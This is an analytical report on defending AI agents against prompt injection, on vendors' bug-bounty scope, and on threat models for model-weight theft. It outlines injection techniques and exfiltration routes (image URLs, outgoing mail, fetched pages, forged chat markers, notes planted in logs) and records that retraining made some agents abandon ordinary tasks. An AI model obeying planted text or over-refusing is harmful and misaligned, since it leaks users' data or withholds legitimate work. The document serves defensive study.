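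Anthropic described a similar programme in November 2025, which plants injections in simulated web pages and rewards the model for refusing to comply with them. Classifiers, models trained to label text as suspicious or harmless, scan outside content before the agent acts on it. Anthropic relies more on human researchers, however, and finds that they consistently outperform automated systems at discovering creative attacks. This is compatible with OpenAI's experience, since each method may find attacks the other misses.

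Both companies also add restrictions to the product. Fortune (2025) reported that Atlas launched with a mode in which the agent works without the user's account credentials, and a "Watch Mode" that keeps the user involved on sensitive sites. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* describes a browser extension that asks before publishing or buying anything and stays off financial sites. These measures limit damage, so in practice the two approaches overlap. OpenAI also advises users against broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", but an assistant that answers suppliers unattended needs roughly that instruction.

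OpenAI has published little evidence of how much its cycle achieves. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*, a spokesperson declined to say whether the Atlas update had measurably reduced successful injections. Anthropic has published more. When it introduced its browser extension in August 2025, it reported that safeguards had cut the success rate of attacks in its tests from 23.6% to 11.2%. By November, it had tested a new model, Opus 4.5, against an attacker allowed 100 attempts per test environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the extension's original safeguards, and 1.4% with improved ones.

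Anthropic gave these improvements as a reason for moving the extension from a research preview to a wider beta release. It also wrote that a 1% success rate "still represents meaningful risk". It accepted that risk in the everyday sense, by releasing the product anyway. Neither company's post gives a success rate that would have been too high for release, so a customer can't tell how close the decision was.

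### Marking untrusted text

An early way to lower the success rate was to mark outside text so that the model could tell it from instructions. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed one such method, spotlighting, in 2024. In a classification by He and colleagues, it belongs with defences that put a boundary around outside text, for example by adding delimiters at the start and end of an email.

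Spotlighting gave little protection when He et al. tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, against five attacks that did not adapt to the defence. It reduced the success rate of a crude instruction to ignore everything earlier from 25.24% to 17.38%. It made almost no difference against ChatInject, which forges the markers a chat system uses to separate speakers and succeeded 46.19% of the time without spotlighting and 45.71% with it. Across all five attacks, the average success rate fell from 33.29% to 29.14%, and the agent completed slightly fewer ordinary tasks.

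This is probably because a delimiter is only text, which an attacker can imitate. Another simple method, repeating the user's request after the outside material, reduced the average to 17.10%. Larger models may follow the markings more reliably than Qwen3-4B, so a company could reasonably keep delimiters as an easy extra defence, but it shouldn't rely on them.

### Success rates published in 2026

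Developers publish very different amounts of information about injection tests. In June 2026, VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four large developers. Anthropic reported injection tests for four kinds of work. OpenAI gave a single score, for known attacks on the connectors that link its model to other services. Google gave no score. Much of the public evidence on current models therefore comes from one company, which has an interest in the result.

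Anthropic's card for Opus 5 gives the following rates, all with extended reasoning on. In the last three rows, the first figure is the share of all attempts that succeeded, and the second is the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Setting and attacker | Attempts allowed | Model alone | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks; attacks that people devised for a competition run by Gray Swan, a security firm | 1, then 15 | 0.2%, then 2.0% | Not reported |
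| Coding; Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, trained against earlier models | 200 per scenario | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen; Shade, optimised on the test cases | 200 per scenario | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Browsing; professional human attackers | 10 per scenario | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

On the Gray Swan benchmark, the most resistant model from a company other than Anthropic was Meta's Muse Spark. Attackers succeeded against it within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% within 15. Anthropic ran the comparison, but the setup would, if anything, have favoured its competitors. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may have included some.

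Attack success rates have fallen quickly. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that when Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, 200 attempts were enough to break it in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards. Opus 5 failed in one scenario out of 14. The two tests may not be identical, but that is unlikely to explain so large a drop. In late 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gave a rate of 63% after 100 attempts on an older Gray Swan benchmark, apparently the one Anthropic has since retired because its models scored too well for the results to distinguish them. People who compare injection to spam can fairly cite these figures, since attacks have become much less likely to work even though the models still read instructions and data in one stream.

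The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* drew a stronger conclusion from the zero in the last row. The safeguard in that test was Anthropic's auto mode, which combines probes that flag suspicious incoming text with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic reasons that an attack must defeat both. Auto mode also stopped every attack on Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, which let through 29.7% without it. Mythos 5 did well on its own in the coding test, so good resistance in one setting doesn't guarantee it in another.

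Even though no attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios, the true success rate in similar scenarios could still be about 2%. Anthropic calls the test adaptive but describes a fixed set of environments that already contain the attacks, so it is unclear how far the attackers could revise them against auto mode. This matters because Nasr and colleagues showed in 2025 that adaptive attackers could bypass many published defences. In coding, where the attacker had 200 attempts, attacks still succeeded in 4 of 40 scenarios with probes switched on. Anthropic tells users that its browser agent "still carries inherent risks".

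Anthropic expects real attackers to do worse than its testers, because real attackers don't know the details of the target system and repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. Both points seem right for an attacker who can only send emails to a company. But an attacker can subscribe to the same product, build a similar assistant and practise on it. The target company would see only the final email, although the product's developer might notice the practice attempts.

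### Why more attacks can make worse training data

The find-and-retrain cycle depends on the assumption that finding more successful attacks produces a better-defended model. He et al. tested this assumption with two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. They ran both against two small open models on 560 practice tasks and collected every injection that worked. They then retrained each model on each collection, once with supervised training and once with reinforcement learning. Supervised training teaches the model to copy recorded correct actions, while reinforcement learning lets it act and rewards it for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection.

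PISmith looked like the better tool. Against Qwen3-4B, it broke 68.75% of the practice tasks and collected 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. He et al. then attacked the retrained models on 40 new tasks with three methods not used in their training, two of which revised the injection for around 250 attempts per task. They recorded the success rate of whichever method did best. The table's last column shows the results for their own attack tool, PIPETTE-Red.

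| Model and retraining method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

In three of the four set-ups, the tool that found more attacks gave the weaker defence. This is limited evidence, because the gap is 19 tasks against 11 in the first row but only one or two tasks in the others, and one of those goes the other way. The tasks were also unusually hard. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* notes that the team chose them because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the percentages don't estimate how often an agent would fail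 in ordinary use.

He and colleagues think the tools kept reusing a few tricks. Once a tool succeeds by telling the agent "the user's task is already complete", it earns a reward each time it repeats the trick in new words. Both tools have measures to encourage variety, but these are based on wording. RL-Hammer's designers had reported that the tool could satisfy its variety measures by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of such variants may learn to resist one trick but remain vulnerable to others.

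PIPETTE-Red rewards new techniques instead. A language model describes how each successful injection works, and software reduces the descriptions to a list of recurring techniques. The tool then receives an additional reward of

$$r = S \times (1 - E)$$

where $S$ is 1 if the injection succeeded and 0 if it failed, and $E$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the known techniques explain it. A reworded version of an old trick has an $E$ near 1 and earns almost nothing. PIPETTE-Red found more attacks than either of the other tools and also gave the best defence in all four set-ups, so a large collection is evidently no handicap if it is varied. Still, He and colleagues have not checked the model that assigns $E$ against human judgement, and they don't claim that lack of variety is the only cause of the difference.

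Retraining can also make an agent overly cautious. After supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama-8B completed 15.46% of ordinary tasks, down from 40.21%. He et al. attribute this kind of loss to training that gives the agent too little information about what it did wrong. An agent that resists an injection but abandons the task gets the same zero reward as one that obeys the attacker. Their full system teaches the agent to look for planted instructions and check whether each planned action serves the user's request. It also scores individual words of the agent's output by whether they are more likely when the agent is told to ignore the injection or when it is told to follow it.

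With this training, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before. Attacks that did not adapt succeeded 0.48% of the time on average, compared with 1.71% for CaMeL on the same model. Under attack, the trained agent completed 57.86% of its users' tasks, compared with 37.05% for CaMeL. This supports the claim that training can preserve usefulness that isolation gives up, although the comparison leaves out attackers who adapt. Adaptive attackers still beat the trained version of GPT-OSS-20B, a larger open model, on 4 of the 40 hard tasks, down from 37. The attack-writing model was small, so a better-equipped attacker might do better. He and colleagues also ran the cycle only once, so they could not find weaknesses that the retraining introduced.

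### What the email assistant's owner would accept

On this view, the company would let the assistant read outside mail, search the files and send replies. The assistant's owner would choose a model with low published attack success rates, switch on the classifiers and require approval for unusual actions, such as emailing a document to a new address. The owner would accept that a hostile email will eventually work, and that the company may learn of it only after the price list has leaked.

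A rough calculation shows why that can be reasonable. Suppose 50 skilled hostile emails arrive each year and a leak costs £200,000. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2% for a single attempt, the company should expect one leak every ten years, an average loss of £20,000 a year. If the assistant saves £60,000 of staff time a year, it is worth having. At GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.1%, the expected loss would be £310,000 a year, and the same assistant would lose the company more than it saved. The choice of model plainly matters, though these rates come from other people's scenarios and the company's own could be quite different.

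The acceptance should therefore apply only to a specific model version and set of safeguards. In Anthropic's browsing test without safeguards, the attack success rate was 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 0.93% for Sonnet 5, so a routine change of model could invalidate the reasons for accepting the risk. The owner should also ask the supplier for more than the number of attacks tested. Help Net Security suggests asking how many distinct techniques the tests covered, how the agent performed against an attacker with hundreds of attempts, and how often it still finished its work.

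Supporters of this approach can point out that refusing the assistant has drawbacks too. Suppliers wait longer for answers, and the clerk who replaces it can also send a file to the wrong person. The argument works best when losses are moderate and the company can recover from them, as with most fraud. If the file store contains a document whose loss would ruin the company, the owner should not rely on an average loss of £20,000 a year and should keep that document out of the assistant's reach.

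## Excluding a class of attack from what counts as a vulnerability

Suppose an outside researcher hides an instruction in an email, gets the assistant to obey it, and reports this to the supplier. The supplier may already accept that some such attacks will succeed, but it still has to decide whether this one counts as a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that its engineers undertake to investigate and, if they can, fix. Many suppliers decide this in advance. A vulnerability disclosure policy sets out what researchers should report and where, and may protect them from legal action. A bug bounty programme also pays for valid reports. Either may list what the supplier won't treat as a vulnerability, which often includes jailbreaks.

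### The case for turning reports away

The engineers who assess reports have limited time. They can repeat an attack that uses an ordinary flaw, such as SQL injection in a website, see whose data it exposes and correct the code. The supplier pays one researcher, and nobody can report that flaw again once it is fixed. If nobody can repeat an attack, fix the flaw behind it or name anyone it harms, time spent on it delays fixing flaws that do endanger customers.

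Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, a post from late 2024, gives three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the user who typed it, so its effect on users is hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a bug, but it struggles to decide whether two differently worded jailbreaks are the same bug. And any model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so fully mitigating them may be infeasible.

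Duplicates and unlimited supply make each other worse. A researcher who was rewarded for one jailbreak could reword it and claim another reward, so Google might spend a lot without making the model much harder to fool. The point about sessions is less convincing in the most serious cases, because someone who gets a model to explain how to make a weapon may harm people who never used the product. It also doesn't apply to indirect prompt injection, where the attacker and the victim are different people.

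Google also had trouble reproducing attacks that researchers reported, even when the researchers sent a clear video. Closely related models respond differently, and further training can make a fault disappear and come back. Models are non-deterministic, so when an attempt fails, Google's staff can't tell whether the report is wrong or the attack works only about once in a hundred tries. They would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing such an attack succeed at least once.

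In the programme's first year, Google received over 140 reports about its generative AI products. About one in six led a product team to make a change, which is similar to the rate for its reward programmes as a whole. This rate doesn't show how useful jailbreak reports would have been, because the programme didn't invite them. Google conceded that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects" and planned grants for researchers to study them. It said it was still working on defences.

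### Google's rewards for what an injection does

In March 2025, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* already treated injections differently from jailbreaks. Google accepted reports of injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account or assets. It excluded jailbreaks and false answers in a user's own session. It accepted reports of backdoors and poisoned training data only if the model's output changed a victim's account or data. Google reasoned that abuse risks are often "inherent to product features", so the remedy is usually to protect the feature against large-scale misuse rather than switch it off.

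Google replaced these rules with a separate AI reward programme in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope because Google considers a reward programme the wrong format for content problems. It asks users to report such problems through the product, where the report can include the model and context.

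Yet the same programme pays up to $20,000 for an attack that modifies a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 for one that extracts sensitive data. Injection is an obvious way to do either. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's examples of attacks that qualify: an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and one that summarises a person's email and sends the summary to the attacker. (The headline's higher figure presumably includes bonuses.) Google therefore won't pay a researcher for showing that its model followed planted text unless the model then did something harmful to another person.

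### Thacker's argument that injection is usually a delivery route

In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, Joseph Thacker defends this division as a bug hunter who earns money from such reports. He used to treat injection as a flaw in its own right, but now thinks that around 95% of the time, the real flaw is what the application lets the model do after the injection has worked.

His example is an application that lets users chat with their email. An attacker sends a message with a hidden note to the AI, and the user later asks for a summary of the inbox. The attacker can steal the summary in at least three ways:

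- The note asks the model to display an image from the attacker's website, with the summary written into the image's address. The user's browser loads the image and so delivers the summary. The developer can fix this by loading images only from a short list of trusted sites.
- The note asks the model to email the summary to the attacker. The developer can require the user to approve outgoing mail.
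- The note asks the model to fetch a web page whose address contains the summary. The developer can remove web access, require approval, or let the model open only addresses that the user supplied.

The injection is nearly the same each time, but the developer needs three separate fixes, each of which still works when the attacker rewrites the note. Willison's list of repaired products supports this, since vendors mostly blocked the route through which data left.

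Thacker complains that some programme managers see "prompt injection" in two reports and close the second as a duplicate, even when the reports describe different flaws. The second researcher then loses the reward and, more seriously, customers may remain exposed to the second flaw. He advises researchers to name the flaw in the report's title, for example "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent". Google couldn't tell which jailbreak reports were duplicates, but a manager can usually identify duplicate injection reports by asking what the developer would have to change.

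The figure of 95% is Thacker's impression, not a count, and he describes an exception. If an AI system reads security logs and raises alerts, an attacker could plant text in a log telling it to ignore a real attack. Restricting the system's tools wouldn't help, because the harm is a wrong judgement. A person could check every log entry, but then the company wouldn't need the system. In such cases Thacker does call injection a vulnerability, and he recommends using better instructions, filters and training, and accepting the remaining risk.

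Thacker's exception could apply to the email assistant, depending on what the company uses it for. If planted text makes the assistant leak the price list, the supplier can block the route by which the list gets out. But if the company also lets the assistant decide which complaints are urgent, a sentence in an email could make it file a serious complaint as trivial, and the supplier would have no route to block. The exception will probably apply more often as companies leave more decisions to these systems.

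### The policies of 264 vendors

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) examined how AI vendors define which attacks count as vulnerabilities. They took 264 companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for each company's disclosure policy on its website, bug bounty platforms and search engines. They found that 168 of the companies had some way to report a vulnerability. Only 48 companies mentioned AI vulnerabilities, and the researchers coded those policies by hand. Two researchers independently coded a sample of 100 passages and agreed closely.

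They sort the vendors into three profiles:

- Proactive, 46 vendors: these explain how to report AI problems. Nine of them actively encourage such reports, 29 add AI to their ordinary rules, and eight offer a separate channel without rewards.
- Silent, 115 vendors: these accept vulnerability reports but haven't updated their own policies to cover AI.
- Restrictive, 103 vendors: these reject AI reports or have no reporting channel.

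The last label is a little misleading, because 96 of the 103 vendors have no channel for AI reports and only seven explicitly refuse them. One of the seven, the Brazilian bank Nubank, calls its exclusion temporary. Vendors whose policies don't mention AI may still fix AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has such a policy but has patched a flaw that let an injection run code on a user's computer.

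The next table gives the number of times that vendors' policies place a type of problem in or out of scope.

| Type of problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---:|---:|
| Access to another customer's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
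| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, and a vendor that bothers to mention injection is probably more prepared for it than the rest. The pattern still fits Google's practice and Thacker's argument. Vendors accept nearly everything that they describe by its result, such as reading another customer's data, and they exclude more of what they describe by what the model said. Prompt injection comes in between, perhaps because the name covers both a harmless trick and a theft. (Harmful and false content accounts for much of the public record of AI incidents, so these exclusions leave out problems that people do experience.)

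Vendors also gave reasons for excluding AI problems, and most denied that the report described a security problem at all. Eight said that researchers had not demonstrated enough impact, and seven that the model was behaving as expected. Five mentioned attacks that they could not reproduce, and four considered the risk low. Only two said that they could not patch the problem, although that reason comes up often in arguments about prompt injection.

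Some of these reasons are easier to defend than others. A vendor can test a claim about impact by asking the researcher who would be harmed and what they would lose. "Expected behaviour" is a weaker reason, because a language model that obeys a planted instruction may be doing what an engineer expects but the opposite of what the customer expects. GitHub says it accepts the low risk as a trade-off between security and usability. It is therefore accepting a risk as well as excluding a class of attack, and someone at GitHub should be accountable for that risk.

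Vendors that do accept reports of AI vulnerabilities generally pay at least as much for them as for other flaws. Of the 33 bounty programmes with public prices for AI vulnerabilities, 20 used the same scale as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

### OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic

Piao and colleagues tracked changes in these policies until August 2025. At that time, OpenAI excluded problems with its models from its bounty programme, on the grounds that they are not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", and offered a separate channel for reporting them. In March 2026, however, it opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems outside conventional security. It now accepts reports of injections in which an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information.

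Under OpenAI's rules, the attack must succeed at least 50% of the time. This threshold spares OpenAI's staff the hundreds of attempts that Google worried about, but it also excludes attacks reliable enough for a criminal to use. If an email hijacks the assistant one time in ten, an attacker who sends it to ten employees has a 65% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. The researcher who found that attack would not qualify.

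OpenAI's programme still excludes jailbreaks that have no demonstrable effect on safety, such as those that only make the model use rude language. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program* adds that OpenAI occasionally runs private bounties for particular harms, including content that could help someone create a biological threat. OpenAI may also reward other flaws that lead directly to harm if there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". It therefore pays for jailbreaks where the possible harm is greatest, which avoids the weakest part of the argument about sessions.

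Microsoft and Anthropic were among the nine vendors that encouraged AI reports in August 2025. Microsoft published a separate severity table for AI flaws and had revised its AI rules more often than any other vendor in the study. Anthropic invited "any reports on model safety concerns" and had expanded its bounty programme, hoping to improve its safeguards. One of the programmes that Piao and colleagues quote concentrates on "universal jailbreaks", which are methods that defeat a model's refusals across many subjects. Restricting a bounty to universal jailbreaks answers part of Google's objection, because they are rarer than ordinary jailbreaks and their effect is easier to judge.

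### Publishing the attacks instead

*There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, an online essay, agrees that a successful injection isn't a vulnerability but objects to vendors who ask researchers to report injections privately. It argues that a vendor who blocks one prompt and announces a fix misleads its customers, since researchers often find another that works the same day. The essay treats each successful attack as a demonstration of the vendor's choice between power and risk, which customers need to see before they can choose sensibly. It would keep private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture, which vendors can correct.

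It compares injections to malware. Security firms don't report each new virus to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows, but share its details so that others can block it. The comparison helps explain who is responsible, but it is less helpful for deciding what to publish. Firms usually share a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies a file without enabling anyone to run it. An injection is ordinary text, so anyone who reads a published example can copy it. A researcher could reduce this problem by describing the technique and its effects but withholding the exact wording until the vendor has fixed what Thacker would call the real flaw.

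### OpenClaw's threat model and its report policy

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers and connect to services such as WhatsApp, Slack and email. It can run commands, read files and send messages. It became popular quickly in early 2026. Its maintainers publish their threat analysis and their rules for vulnerability reports.

OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* follows a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It gives direct prompt injection, in which the attacker sends messages to the agent, a high likelihood, a critical impact and the top priority. Indirect injection, through a web page or a poisoned email, has a high likelihood and a high impact, and is one priority level lower. OpenClaw's *Execution (AML.TA0005)* has the detailed entries. In a public contest, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against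 Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the maintainers also record that adaptive attackers still succeed more than 80% of the time against the best defences.

The maintainers nevertheless close many reports of this top-priority threat without action. Under OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, an injection does not count as a vulnerability unless it bypasses a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. A policy here is a rule about which tools the agent may use, and a sandbox is an isolated environment where its commands run.

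These two positions are consistent. A priority rating indicates how much effort the threat deserves. Another report that someone fooled the model would give the maintainers nothing new to fix, because they already advise users to assume that attackers can manipulate it. OpenClaw also asks researchers to demonstrate an impact and propose a fix, to filter out the many reports it receives from automated scanners.

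The exclusion used to be much broader. As late as release 2026.2.22, OpenClaw's *Security Policy* listed "Prompt injection attacks" as out of scope with no exception. Read literally, that wording would have excluded an injection that escaped the sandbox. A later version excludes only attack chains that bypass no boundary.

Two flaws from spring 2026 show how the narrower rule applies. OpenClaw lets its agent adjust some of its own settings, and before release 2026.4.20 a prompt-injected model could also change protected ones, such as the sandbox policy. Rapid7, a security company, lists this flaw under a CVE, a public identifier that lets other organisations track a known vulnerability. The maintainers fixed a similar flaw in release 2026.4.23 by letting the agent change only a short list of settings. OSV (2026), a database of flaws in open-source software, records that they rated it as high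 severity because the agent "is not a trusted principal" in their security model. The maintainers would not have acted on an injection that only fooled the model, but these reports counted because the model could then cross a boundary that OpenClaw had undertaken to defend.

The rule works only if researchers know where the boundaries are, and OpenClaw's documents conflict on this. In the trust model, the agent by default runs commands on the user's computer without asking for approval, and the maintainers call this intentional. But on its security programme's page, OpenClaw tells users that by default commands need approval unless they are on an approved list. The threat model's diagram shows a sandbox as the default, but in its security guide of May 2026, OpenClaw describes sandboxing as opt-in. Some of these pages may be out of date. If the looser settings are the real defaults, a poisoned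 email could run a command on someone's computer without bypassing any safeguard, and the maintainers would probably close the report.

Google's test would give a different result because it is based on what happened to the victim. A rule based on boundaries is awkward by comparison, because the fewer boundaries a developer promises to defend, the fewer vulnerabilities its product can have. OpenClaw's maintainers have a reasonable defence, since their users run their own copies and choose their own settings, and the project has no budget for rewards. Google runs its products itself and can change their capabilities. A supplier that hosts an email assistant for paying customers is much closer to Google's position, and should judge reports by the harm to the customer.

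The maintainers make a plainer mistake in their table for direct injection, where they list the exclusion of reports under "current mitigations", next to pattern detection and the marking of outside text. Refusing a report doesn't make an attack less likely or less harmful, so it doesn't belong in that list.

### Three kinds of scope for the email assistant

A supplier that calls prompt injection "out of scope" could mean that its engineers did not analyse the threat, that it does not promise its product will stop such attacks, or that its security team does not accept reports of them. OpenClaw's programme page says that "Nothing is out of scope". The maintainers mean that their security work covers every component, but they still turn away many types of report.

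A supplier of the email assistant could set out all three separately. In the table, the supplier sells the assistant with a mail-server rule that blocks mail to unknown addresses.

| What a researcher shows | Analysed in the threat model | Promised to the customer | Accepted as a vulnerability report |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee gets the assistant to write an insult that only he sees | Yes | No | No |
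| Hidden text makes the assistant summarise an email misleadingly | Yes | No | No, but the supplier collects examples for training |
| Hidden text makes the assistant try to send out the price list, and the rule blocks the mail | Yes | Only that the rule will hold | No |
| Hidden text gets the price list past the rule | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a flaw in the mail rule |

A company that reads only the report policy might conclude that misleading summaries are harmless, or that nobody has thought about them. If it reads only the threat model, it might expect the supplier to fix them. It needs the column of promises most, because it must handle any threat that the supplier has analysed but made no promise about. For misleading summaries, it might tell employees to open the original email before they approve a payment.

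The supplier could also sell the assistant without the mail rule. Hidden text could then make the assistant send the price list to a stranger without bypassing anything, and under a rule like OpenClaw's the supplier could close a report of the leak. The company should therefore ask, before it buys, whether the supplier would treat such a leak as a vulnerability.

It should ask the same about the language model inside the product, which the supplier may have bought from another developer. Piao and colleagues point out that researchers may not know which company to report to. The supplier could blame the model for following instructions in the email, and the model's developer could blame the supplier for connecting it to a mail server. Piao and colleagues recommend that suppliers either forward such reports or name the AI services they depend on.

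The company shouldn't copy the supplier's exclusions into its own rules for employees. If the mail rule blocks an attempt to send out the price list, the supplier has nothing to repair and would close the case. Employees should still report the email, because it shows that somebody is trying to steal from the company.

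## Stating which attackers and harms the defences do not cover

The supplier of the email assistant may build it to withstand fraudsters and thieves, but not a foreign intelligence service that could bribe one of the supplier's engineers. The best reason to state this limit is that every product has one, stated or not. Stopping a better-equipped attacker costs more, and at some point the supplier stops paying. A customer told only that the assistant is "secure" can't tell where the limit lies. If the supplier states it, a bakery can accept it and a defence ministry can buy something else. An auditor can also test the claim by hiring people with a fraudster's skills to try to break in.

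### Theft of model weights

The limits of the defences matter most for model weights, because a developer can do little after a theft. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, a thief avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4. The thief needs only the hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the weights may reveal, and can then use the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. RAND counts at least one case in which a leading model of its time leaked irreversibly.

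RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, from amateurs to the most important operations of the most capable states, and defined a security level for each class. Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, says in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, that there are 38 distinct ways to reach the weights. The experts estimated how feasible each one would be for each class of attacker.

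These estimates are rough averages of opinion. RAND included some methods on the word of several experts because public evidence was missing. It describes the five classes as thresholds along a continuum. RAND also states that the report doesn't cover jailbreaks, theft of training data or models whose developers have published the weights. The levels are still useful because they give developers and governments a shared meaning for "secure against criminals".

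The highest level, SL5, is for a developer that a leading state has made a top-priority target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes such attackers as having expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. RAND's report called SL5 "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community, in a passage that Anthropic cited and Blockchain News reported. Part of the difficulty is probably commercial, because customers expect a model to always be online and the developer therefore can't keep its weights offline.

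People have worked on defending AI systems against the best-resourced attackers since 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt at requirements for AI data centres. Anthropic (2026) reported in April 2026 that it had launched its planned "moonshot" research projects, which include work on security against these attackers. Neither effort is evidence that a data centre has kept such an attacker out. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected this to become less common.

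A state might also steal the ideas behind a model instead of its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the five levels to these ideas and identifies 44 ways to obtain them. Some of the ideas can leak in a short conversation, so even perfect security for stored files would not fully protect them.

### Whom Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covered

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) gives an example of an explicit exclusion. It tied safeguards to what a model could do. A model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons needed a set of safeguards called ASL-3 (a different standard from RAND's SL3). The table compares the attackers in scope for ASL-3's security measures with RAND's classes, though the match is approximate.

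| RAND's class of attacker | RAND's level | Treatment under ASL-3, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | SL1 | In scope |
| Professionals looking for easy targets | SL2 | In scope |
| Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | SL3 | Syndicates in scope; insiders only if they have no access to systems that process the weights |
| Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | SL4 | In scope only if the techniques are broad and untargeted |
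| Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions | SL5 | Out of scope |

Anthropic also excluded roughly ten non-state groups that have a state's resources or backing and can develop new attacks. It reasoned that further testing should confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase the excluded attackers' ability to do harm. A state with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model that is dangerous because it can teach undergraduates. Once a model could substantially help a state's weapons programme, Anthropic expected to require the stricter ASL-4 standard.

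This exclusion is better than most because it names the attackers, gives a reason and identifies a test that could overturn it. But the reason covers only how the thief itself would use the model. A state that stole the weights could publish them, sell them or lose them to another thief, and the model could then reach the novices ASL-3 was meant to keep away from it.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its security standard covered. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state was behind them. The word "sophisticated" is misleading, because Anthropic applied it to any employee who has standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore did not cover an ordinary engineer with a grudge and the right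 permissions, although RAND lists insiders among the attackers that its third security level should stop.

Anthropic explains the change in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The weapons threat it had in mind requires many people to have access to an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft to give them that access. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights, so those employees added little to the overall risk. The comparison with jailbreaks is reasonable, but a developer can't recall stolen weights the way it can patch a jailbreak. The small number of employees is also less reassuring because one theft would be enough.

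At the time, all of Anthropic's models still needed only the lower ASL-2 standard, so the change did not remove any required protection from a model in use. But Anthropic had made the higher standard easier to meet before any of its models needed it.

### What Anthropic promises now

Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table gives the parts of version 3.4, in force from July 2026, that concern theft and misuse.

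| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic's recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Show that individuals and small teams gain little from misuse or theft; guard against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend protections of that strength to more uses | Make success unlikely even for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
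| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work and publish reports on the risks | Reach roughly SL4, stop users backed by top-tier states, and restrain every insider, including the chief executive |

The recommendations in the last row cover the attackers that Anthropic excluded in 2025, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Version 2.2 required at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to protect against theft by states, for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic has since redefined that capability, so the two versions don't match exactly, but protection against states went from a requirement for such a model in 2025 to mostly a recommendation by 2026.

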